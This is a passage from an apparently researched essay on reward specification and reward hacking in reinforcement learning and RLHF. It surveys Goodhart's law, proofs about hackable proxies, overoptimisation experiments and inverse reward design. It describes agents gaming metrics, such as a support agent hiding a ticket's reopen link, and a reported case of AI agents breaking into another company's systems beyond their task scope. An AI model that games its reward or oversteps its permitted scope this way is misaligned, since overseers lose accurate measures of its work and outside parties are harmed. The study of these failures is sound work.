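**Continuity** requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. People with absolute priorities reject this. A doctor may hold that no amount of time saved justifies any risk of giving a patient a drug she is allergic to. A finite penalty cannot express that rule. If the mistake loses 1,000 points and an early discharge earns 2, training will favour taking the risk whenever it is below 1 in 500. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against representing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards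 because optimisation can trade them away.

Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. Defining the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings makes the reward hypothesis true almost by definition. But the reward then depends on everything that has happened so far, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

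Their fifth axiom, **temporal γ-indifference**, removes the dependence on the past. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the difference in their value to change only by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The company that wants consistent replies violates this axiom. Let A be a formal chat reply and B an informal one. The company prefers A after a formal email and B after an informal one. But u(A) − u(B) has a fixed sign, and multiplying it by a nonnegative number cannot reverse that sign. This axiom is probably the easiest of the five to reject, since it requires that what has already happened never change which future is better. Violations of it are also the easiest to repair, because the designer can add the relevant past to what the agent observes.

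When all five axioms hold, an efficient algorithm can build both the reward and the discount factor from the preferences. The discount factor may differ from one step to another, and on this account it is part of what a person wants.

In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues ask designers to know what they give up when they write a reward, and to stay open to other ways of stating goals, including constraints, measures of risk and logical formulas. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon the reward hypothesis.

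### Several goals, risk and what could happen

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examined multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express a task of each kind, and found that Markov rewards cannot express most of these tasks. "Most" here refers to all mathematically possible tasks, so it is not an estimate for real projects.

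A reward that combines several objectives by weighting them can fail even in a small example. Suppose a clinic can give ten appointments to the north of a town and none to the south, the reverse, or four to each. If the reward puts weight w on the north and 1 − w on the south, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the even plan never scores highest, whatever the weights.

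In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors answer Silver and colleagues by arguing for explicitly multi-objective rewards, with a separate number for each objective. Three of them, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), made a similar case to AI safety researchers on the Alignment Forum in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, applying the argument to systems that people could trust to share their aims. With separate numbers, a system can learn several policies that balance the objectives differently, and people can choose among them after seeing what each one does.

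Silver and colleagues anticipated some of this. They regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive problems as special cases, and argue that a solution to the general problem will cover them, whereas a specialised solution usually won't generalise. In the clinic example, the designer could give a single reward at the end of the month, equal to the smaller of the two areas' totals. The even plan would then earn 4 and the lopsided plans 0. One number is enough, provided that the state keeps both running totals and somebody has already decided that the worse-served area is what counts. Separate numbers let people put off that decision until they can see the options. This helps anyone who cannot say in advance what a fair balance would be, although they still make a trade-off when they choose.

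Silver and colleagues list risk-averse utilities among the things a reward can represent, while Skalse and Abate find that a reward cannot represent most risk-sensitive tasks. They can both be right, because "risk" covers different aims. A clinic that wants few patients to wait more than four hours can track each patient's wait and apply a penalty when it passes four hours. Suppose instead that the clinic wants waits to vary little between patients. Having every patient wait ten minutes is then as good as having every patient wait an hour, and tossing a coin for each patient to choose between those waits is worse. But if the first two policies have equal expected rewards, the coin toss must have the same expected reward, so the reward cannot mark it as worse. Remembering more about one patient's visit cannot help, because the variation is between patients. The designer would have to treat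 the clinic's whole day as a single run.

An example of a modal aim is "never leave the customer unable to undo what you did". The same events can satisfy this aim at one company and violate it at another whose refund rules prevent the customer from undoing them. A designer can list the irreversible states and penalise them, but the list goes out of date whenever the rules change. The same problem explains the finding that one reward may not serve a task in several environments. Skalse and Abate say that reinforcement learning researchers had not systematically studied modal tasks before, and sketch algorithms designed for some of the tasks that rewards cannot express.

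Designers can still state precise aims when a goal does not fit a single reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a framework based on constraints as a more direct and intuitive way to specify some behaviour. A support manager could then write "leave at most 2 per cent of tickets unanswered" instead of searching for a penalty that produces that figure. Such a limit is at least as easy to inspect as a weight, and easier for most people to argue about. Zhao cautions that in medicine, a limit on the average may not be enough if a rare violation is severe. Hospitals may also need rules that block particular actions, and clinicians with the authority to overrule the system.

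### What people manage to write

Even where a suitable reward exists, somebody has to find it. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) compared how well people without AI expertise could state objectives in two forms. A goal was a list of facts that should be true at the end, such as "the suitcase is in the office". A reward was a grid of points for taking a given action while a given fact was true. Fifteen people watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, and tried to write a goal and a reward that would produce each behaviour. The researchers computed the behaviour each reward would produce and checked it against the video.

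The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right, but 21 of the 45 rewards were correct and only 8 of the 45 goals. The usual mistake with goals was to include a fact that was true only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase it later put down. The advantage of rewards disappeared when the researchers changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true. Five new participants then got 11 of 15 goals and 10 of 15 rewards right. In a third version, which gave points for facts alone, each form scored 10 out of 15. A separate group of fifteen predicted behaviour from a finished objective and was right about 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with rewards.

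People still disliked writing rewards. In the main study, writing rewards took about 80 per cent longer than writing goals and scored 12.7 on a 20-point scale of mental workload, compared with 9.4 for goals. Nearly nine in ten participants found goals easier to specify.

The results are encouraging evidence that ordinary people can read a reward, which outsiders would need to do to contest one. But the tasks were tiny, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no element of chance, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The videos also showed participants the intended behaviour, so they only had to translate it into points and never had to decide whether a faster trip was worth a rougher ride. Four of the 21 correct rewards made some other behaviour equally good, so a system trained on them might not have done what the video showed.

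Reinforcement learning specialists also have trouble writing rewards. Rani and colleagues cite *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), by Serena Booth and five co-authors, which reports oversights and inaccuracies in specialists' rewards. Its subtitle names two faults, overfitting and invalid task specifications. A designer overfits a reward by tuning it until one learning algorithm, with one set of settings, behaves well. Someone else who takes that reward as a description of the task and trains a different algorithm on it may get different behavior. Trial and error can therefore produce a reward that works but does not describe the task its designer intended.

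In a standard classroom example, a robot on a grid of twelve squares earns +1 for reaching a flag and −1 for entering a fire, and 35 per cent of its moves slip sideways. Abel and colleagues wanted the robot to be extremely cautious near the fire, even steering in a safe direction and waiting for a slip to carry it forward. A standard learning algorithm learned exactly this behaviour from a reward that their method designed for the purpose. When trained on the usual reward, which looks like a plain description of the task, it learned similar but not identical behaviour.

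### Rewards for patient care

In medicine, people more often disagree about what the goal should be. Zhao's September 2026 review of reinforcement learning in health care discusses the measures researchers usually put into rewards. Mortality matters most but gives a sparse signal, since most decisions are not followed by a death. Length of stay is quick to record, but a system rewarded for short stays may discharge people too early. Adherence, meaning whether patients follow their treatment, counts as success even when the treatment does them no good. Rewarding the number of patients treated can conflict with continuity of care and fairness.

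Researchers often combine such measures into a weighted total, and the weights reflect judgements about timing, severity and whose interests come first. Zhao therefore wants studies to test, as a primary analysis, whether changing the reward's definition changes the policy. If a small change produces a qualitatively different policy, he writes, "the study has discovered a specification problem, not selected a winner".

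The test would check for switches like the support desk's, where raising the time penalty made neglect score better than work. As an invented example, suppose a hospital discharge system's reward falls by 1 point for each day a patient stays and by c points for each readmission. For a certain kind of patient, one more day in hospital cuts the risk of readmission from 20 to 12 per cent. The extra day raises the expected reward if 0.08 × c is more than 1, which means c must be above 12.5. The system therefore sends every such patient home when c is 12 and keeps them all for the extra day when c is 13.

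Near the break-even point the two policies score almost equally, so a switch like this is not always a fault. It becomes a problem when many patients fall close to that point and nobody at the hospital can justify choosing 13 over 12.

Zhao's review is narrative and pools no results, and its advice on rewards is an argument about good practice. Nobody has shown that studies which run the test go on to treat patients better. But Zhao recommends keeping information that a reward function cannot contain. Researchers should document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules the system may never break. If a language model has turned a programme's aims into a reward, they should also be able to trace each term to what somebody asked for.

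## The case that a measure fails once a system is trained on it

A hospital could follow all of Zhao's advice, agree on its weights, trace each term of the reward to somebody's request, and still run into trouble. The terms are measurements, and a measurement may stop meaning what it did once a system trains on it. On the support desk, a closed ticket was good evidence of a solved problem only because staff closed tickets when they had solved the problem. An agent rewarded for closing tickets doesn't share that habit, so a ticket it closes may not be good evidence of a solved problem.

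### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when authorities use them for control. For example, a central bank might notice that a measure of the money supply moves with inflation and try to hold down inflation by holding down that measure, but banks and borrowers then find other ways to lend and borrow. Around the same time, the American social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more heavily officials rely on a public statistic, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it. The idea is now called Goodhart's law and is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

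The management scholar Steven Kerr described a related mistake, also in 1975, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them for their research. Even if publications remain a good measure of research, the university has rewarded something other than what it wanted.

A designer can make either mistake, but writing the reward down helps much more with Kerr's than with Goodhart's. In Kerr's case, anyone who knows the aim can read the reward and see that the two differ. Goodhart's problem may be invisible when the designer chooses the reward, because the proxy is still a good one then.

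### What happens to the unmeasured task

A measure can also do damage without anyone gaming it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Suppose a support worker answers tickets and writes help pages, which save later customers from having to ask. The company can count the tickets but can't measure the benefit of the help pages. On a fixed salary, she loses no money by spending an afternoon on help pages. If the company starts paying her £2 for each closed ticket and she can close four an hour, each hour she spends on help pages costs her £8, so she may stop writing them even if she solves every ticket honestly.

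Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a stronger incentive for the measured task can leave the employer worse off. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract may contain no bonus. Their result depends on the tasks competing for the same effort, and on the worker being willing to do a reasonable amount of both without a bonus.

Reinforcement learning meets only the first of these conditions. An agent that spends time on one ticket has less time for others, but a policy that receives no reward learns nothing, so the designer cannot give a fixed reward regardless of performance and expect good work anyway. The nearest equivalent to fixed pay is to start with a system that already behaves tolerably and limit how far training can change it.

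### Patching the support desk's reward

Under the company's original reward, honest work earns an average of 0.3 per ticket, while closing a ticket after one minute without solving anything earns 0.95.

Suppose the manager notices that customers reopen 60 per cent of the tickets closed unsolved, and adds a penalty of 2 for each reopened ticket. Closing a ticket unsolved now earns

0.95 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.25.

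If customers leave solved tickets closed, honest work still earns 0.3, so training should favour it. This is a sensible repair on the evidence the manager has.

But customers reopened 60 per cent of those tickets when nothing in training depended on the figure. The agent also writes the message announcing that a ticket is closed. Some versions of that message might put the link for reopening at the top, some might bury it under three paragraphs, and some might leave it out. Training will favour whichever version leads to the fewest reopened tickets. If customers now reopen only 10 per cent of the unsolved tickets, closing them unsolved earns

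0.95 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.75,

which is more than twice the return on honest work. The manager's dashboard would show fewer reopened tickets, exactly as it would if the agent had become better at solving problems.

A larger penalty may not fix this. Suppose customers also reopen 5 per cent of the tickets that the agent did solve, perhaps because they thought of another question. Since honest work closes 80 per cent of tickets, that comes to 0.04 reopenings per ticket. With a penalty of k per reopening, honest work earns 0.3 − 0.04k and closing tickets unsolved earns 0.95 − 0.1k. Honest work earns more only when k is above about 10.8. At that level both earn less than zero, so the agent does better by ignoring the customer, which earns 0. No value of k makes honest work the best policy, so the manager needs a different measurement.

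### How good a proxy would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need for this never to happen. They call a proxy and a true reward **hackable** if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is **unhackable**, and no change that raises the proxy return can lower the true return.

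Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that includes only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A reward that includes the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because the omitted kitchen is never worth more to the owner than a room the reward includes.

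The second reward becomes hackable too if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning the attic every other day scores an average of 0.5 on the proxy and cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0, but the owner values the first at 0.5 and the second at 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. When the available policies include all the small variations on some policy, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy as the true reward does or rank them all as equal. This is because a return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Unless a non-constant proxy return increases in the same direction as the true return, some small change in those frequencies raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. The problem remains even if only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered. If the list of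 policies is finite, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking.

Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward written for a narrow job will be hackable with respect to people's wider values, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to leave those values out. They also call their own definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies as a failure even if training would never come across them. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

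### Why the true return rises before it falls

Training on a proxy reward often improves performance on the true objective at first, then worsens it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It represents each policy as a point determined by how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points fill a solid shape with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the shape and can only move along it, which raises the proxy return further but may lower the true return.

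A simplified version of the support desk, without the time penalty or failed attempts, has this structure. The agent has 55 minutes. Solving a ticket takes ten minutes, and closing one without solving it takes one minute. The proxy counts all closed tickets, while the true reward counts only solved ones, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. Training starts from zero closed tickets and adds solved and unsolved ones in equal numbers until there are five of each and the time is used up. After that, giving up one solved ticket makes room for ten unsolved ones, and the proxy return rises from 10 to 55 as the number of solved tickets falls from five to zero.

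Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 squares a side, using randomly drawn rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, an effect they describe as common but not universal. Because the rewards were random, the figure gives little idea of how often a real designer's proxy will fail, but it does count against treating Goodhart's law as a certainty.

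### Defining hacking against ordinary behaviour

If nearly every proxy is hackable, calling a proxy "hackable" doesn't distinguish dangerous proxies from serviceable ones. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore start from how people choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, the "base policy", and picks a quantity that correlates with the intended outcome under that behaviour. For human drivers, for example, a higher average speed generally means a shorter commute.

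Under their definition, a reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition therefore excludes rewards opposed to the goal, as well as mediocre policies that still improve on the base. On the support desk, the base policy could be the staff's current practice. An agent that solved fewer problems than the staff would then be hacking the reward, however many tickets it closed.

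This definition allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy never reaches. That is realistic, since people check a measure only against behaviour they have seen. The danger lies in these unreached situations because training can lead a system into them.

### Pan's experiment with more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether a flawed reward does more damage as agents become more capable. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood-sugar control in diabetes, and for an Atari game. They trained policies on each proxy, varying the number of network parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand, and scored the policies with the true reward.

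In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the policies grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly, with a visible change in behaviour. In one case, the proxy rewarded average speed, although the aim was to shorten journeys. Smaller policies learned to merge self-driving cars onto a highway with little disruption to traffic. Larger ones stopped the cars on the slip road, which raised the average speed because the many vehicles already on the highway moved faster, but left the cars on the slip road stuck. A city that tested only the smaller policies would have had little warning of this.

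The kind of fault seems to have mattered. Of the four proxies that included the right considerations but gave one too little weight, only one led to a fall, compared with three of the four that measured the wrong thing or left something out. These are too few cases to be sure, but they suggest that whether a penalty should be 12 or 13 may matter less than what the formula omits.

Pan and colleagues deliberately designed faulty proxies, so five in nine does not estimate how often designers go wrong. They also decided what counted as the true reward. In the blood-sugar simulation, they treated the patient's health as the proxy and included the cost of treatment in the true objective. Laidlaw and colleagues later used the same environment with health as the true reward and a proxy that favoured cheap insulin. A policy that succeeds under one paper's true reward could therefore count as hacking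 under the other's.

### Gao's curve

The second experiment concerned language models, which companies often train on a reward model. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far answers can be optimised against such a model before they get worse. Hiring people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

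One method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimisation. To measure how far this moves the output from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

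R(d) = d(a − b·d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The first term is the gain from choosing better answers, and the second is the loss from choosing answers that the proxy overrates.

With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score is d − 0.1d². It rises to 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to zero at d = 10 and is negative after that. At d = 10 the optimisation has produced no net gain, though somebody watching only the proxy score might see steady progress.

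These values only illustrate the shape of the curve. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take roughly 200 billion answers to each question, whereas the largest experiment used 60,000, which gives a d of about 3.2. Gao and colleagues had chosen the formula from data with n up to 1,000, so the larger experiment was a proper test, and the formula correctly predicted its result. With reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the curve was d(a − b·log d).

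The paper discusses four versions of Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The mildest, called regressional, comes from noise and cannot explain why quality falls instead of just levelling off. If the proxy is true quality plus an independent error that varies just as much, picking high scorers selects partly for lucky errors. Only half of the apparent gain is then real, but quality still rises.

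Gao and colleagues favour the extremal explanation. Longer answers may be better throughout the training examples, so the proxy scores length highly. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the examples, where extra length no longer makes an answer better. In the causal version, informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In the adversarial version, a policy manipulates the measurement, as the support agent did when its messages hid the link for reopening a ticket. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

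Gao and colleagues' findings on capability differ from Pan's. A 6-billion-parameter language model reached its peak at nearly the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This suggests that a larger model need not exploit a given reward more, though a comparison of only two sizes doesn't overturn the traffic result.

The curve has held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the version of the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. The language model GPT-4 was the judge in that study. All these experiments use a model in place of people, so they don't measure any gap between what a judge prefers and what would help.

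### Acemoglu on recent misbehaviour

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, October 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu uses this argument to explain a run of security failures at AI companies. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Acemoglu blames imperfect metrics, whereas many observers saw models becoming too powerful to control. He argues that companies use reinforcement learning to raise user approval, engagement, task completion and test scores, and get cheating, flattery and confident wrong answers as a result. He quotes a log in which an agent acknowledged that the break-in was out of scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

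He suspects the damage accumulates. Companies repeatedly adjust one large model for tasks such as coding, legal work and mathematics, and each round may overfit the model to that task's metric and distort its behaviour elsewhere. He calls the result "distorted intelligence" and compares it to a car with an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes.

The log fits this account but can't establish it, because it records the reasoning that accompanied an action, not which training reward made that reasoning likely. The phrase "peers doing it" could reflect imitation as easily as a metric. Acemoglu himself says the models are too opaque for anyone to know for sure. He may also distinguish too sharply between faulty metrics and excessive power. In Pan's traffic simulation, the speed reward was equally faulty for every policy, but only the larger policies left cars stranded.

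Acemoglu proposes simpler metrics, which he thinks would be harder to game, and separate applications for narrow tasks, each with its own carefully calibrated measures. The case for simpler metrics is doubtful, because they usually leave more out, and an omission made the cleaning robot's reward hackable. The case for narrow applications has more support, because a system with fewer possible actions has fewer ways to score well for the wrong reason. Holmström and Milgrom similarly suggested giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. But a narrow task doesn't make its metric safe, since a legal application can still win cases by means its owner would reject.

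Acemoglu also sees a precedent in social media companies' pursuit of a few narrow metrics. Gilbert and colleagues write in their white paper that YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day while critics accused it of radicalising viewers and promoting disturbing videos to children. They do not settle how much of the harm on such sites comes from the metric and how much from the presence of the material.

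### Stopping early, staying close and measuring better

Practitioners can reasonably reply that Gao's curve rises before it falls, so they can stop near the top. They can also penalise a policy for moving too far from its starting point, or improve the proxy. Skalse and colleagues accept that, up to 2022, people had usually avoided reward hacking in practice, with some care.

Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for stopping training early. The designer estimates the largest angle, θ, that could separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. In the 55-minute example, the gain is about 1.41 until all 55 minutes are used and about 0.90 afterwards. For an angle of 45 degrees, the threshold is 1, so training stops with five solved tickets, close to the maximum of 5.5. But a designer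 who thought the angle was at most 30 degrees would use a threshold of 0.71, and training would continue until no tickets were solved.

With a correct bound on the angle, the rule prevented every decline in the experiments. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as going further might lower at least one reward within that angle. That loss is worth accepting where a decline would be dangerous. To estimate the angle, the designer needs some knowledge of the true reward, such as expert judgements of a sample of behaviour.

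**Limits on drift.** Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on improvement over the base policy. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let χ² measure how much the trained policy's pattern of states and actions differs from the base policy's. With both gains in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)].

If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain and χ² are both 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the policy has to move further to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

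How well a limit on drift works depends on which kind of drift the designer limits. The usual penalty for language models compares the actions that the old and new policies would choose in each state. In the blood-sugar simulation, a policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the base policy by that standard, and still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with no limit scored −599 on the true reward, against −72.6 for the base policy, where higher is better. Penalising differences in actions brought the score back to about −73, no better than the base. Penalising differences in both actions and the situations reached raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. Both penalised scores use the best penalty strength, which a designer who can't measure the true reward may struggle to find.

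In the COVID simulation, the best limit on drift from ordinary behaviour improved the score from −12.3 to −10.2, while training on the true reward reached −2.7. Staying close to that behaviour protects whatever is good about it but gives up some of the new solutions that are a reason to use reinforcement learning. For Gao's language models, a penalty on divergence worked much like early stopping. It halted the policy sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

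In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. On their assumptions, dividing a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that researchers often take the proxy as given, without asking how much divergence its preference data can support.

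Correcting one known fault in a reward may not stop over-optimisation. The 2024 study of direct methods added a correction for length, and found that it did not cure the problem and might have made it worse. Accuracy before training is not a sufficient test either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and an irrelevant feature that people favoured. It constructs a case in which the reward looks predictive in the training data, yet optimising it lowers the share of acceptable answers. More hopefully, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a repaired reward cannot lead to a worse outcome than the reference policy. But even a strong proxy can be hacked with enough optimisation, as Laidlaw and colleagues found when they trained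 a language model on the large reward model that served as their true reward.

The losses can therefore stay small when the starting behaviour is acceptable, the system doesn't move far from it, and somebody can check the intended outcome by other means. The company running the support desk could do this cheaply by phoning 200 randomly chosen customers a month. The calls would show the share of solved problems to within about seven percentage points, enough to notice a fall from 80 per cent to 60. The company would have to keep the answers out of the reward. It should also expect them to become less reliable if the manager keeps using them to choose between versions of the agent, since the calls would then be a target too.

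## The case for learning the objective from people

Customers can say whether a problem went away without using a formula, and the company that phones 200 of them a month relies on this. Some researchers would build the whole objective from judgements like these. Most people can't write down everything they want from a support agent, but they can pick the better of two replies or demonstrate a good one. On this view, a system should infer the objective from what people choose, say and do. If somebody has written a reward, the system should treat it as one more piece of evidence about what that person wants.

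### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer whose robot has to reach a target. She expects it to cross dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which she never considered. Her reward gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

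Their method assumes that a designer tends to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the situations she had in mind. If w is the true reward and w̃ is the one she wrote, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V),

where ∝ means "is proportional to", V is the true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in her training environment, and β reflects how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible true reward. The training environment contained no lava, so a reward that punishes lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. What she wrote is no evidence for either over the other.

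The robot then plans cautiously, for example by taking the route with the best worst case. Suppose it loses 1 point per step. A direct route takes four steps, two of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes ten. If the written reward adds 0 points for each lava square, the direct route scores −4 and the detour −10, so a robot that follows that reward literally drives through the lava. If the robot also allows for values of +1 or −10 per lava square, the direct route could score −2, −4 or −24. The detour scores −10 in every case, so the robot takes it.

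If the possible values had been only +1, 0 and −1, the direct route's worst score would have been −6, and the robot would have taken that route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to supply a range of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one.

The researchers tested the method in simulated grid worlds where lava appeared only after the design stage and covered about 5 per cent of the map. Robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when no sensor had a category for lava. All the robots did worse when the reward relied on a terrain classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target. The researchers supplied the flawed rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles real designers' mistakes.

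The same caution would keep the robot away from an unforeseen pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, mentions another form of caution, which compares each state's reward with that of a baseline. If the baseline is the robot's starting position, a robot that is very uncertain about rewards will tend to stay where it is.

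Inverse reward design keeps the written reward but requires its designer to record more. For the support desk, the company would also have to describe the tickets the designer had in mind, because the reward is evidence of the intended goal only for tickets like those.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with instructions that don't cover everything. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible circumstance, and almost nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably did not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

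Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Some gaps come from a lack of foresight, as when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game and it learned to circle the targets without finishing the race. Others remain because working out and coding for every contingency is expensive. A reward may also leave out a goal that no known method can train a system to pursue, much as a contract may leave out a condition that no court could verify. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

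Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. A buyer doesn't need a clause about rotten peas if any court would infer one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build systems that can fill gaps in a reward in a similar way, by drawing on surrounding norms and institutions.

The comparison is imperfect, as they point out, because a supplier has her own interests, whereas an AI system is supposed to share its designer's goal. But a conflict can arise as soon as training starts on a reward that differs from that goal. The two cases also differ in accountability, because a system that fills a gap in its reward need not explain itself, whereas a judge who reads a term into a contract usually has to give reasons, and the losing side may be able to appeal.

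If gaps in a reward are unavoidable, finding one does not prove that the designer was careless. A critic would also have to ask which gaps the designer could reasonably have foreseen, and how she planned to deal with the others.

### Training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, does without a written reward function. Researchers developed it for robots and other control problems, and companies later used it to train chatbots. In its usual form it has four steps:

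1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater picks the better one, following written instructions. The raters repeat this for thousands of pairs.
3. Engineers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write answers that score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

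The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater will choose A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that raters will choose A is 73 per cent. The chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and 88 per cent when A leads by 2. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, so if raters choose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's score should end up about 1 higher than B's.

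The formula's prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as any other pair one point apart. A high score therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to lower-scoring ones, not that it is good. The formula also doesn't separate raters' doubt from disagreement among them. A 73–27 split could mean that every rater leaned slightly towards A, or that 73 raters firmly preferred A and 27 firmly preferred B.

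In the fourth step, each answer earns

score − λ × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_old is the probability that the original model would have written the answer, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer eight times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.1. With λ at 0.2 the penalty is about 0.4, so the change is worthwhile only if it improves the score by roughly that much. The penalty limits the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but somebody has to choose λ.

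### Where the choices go

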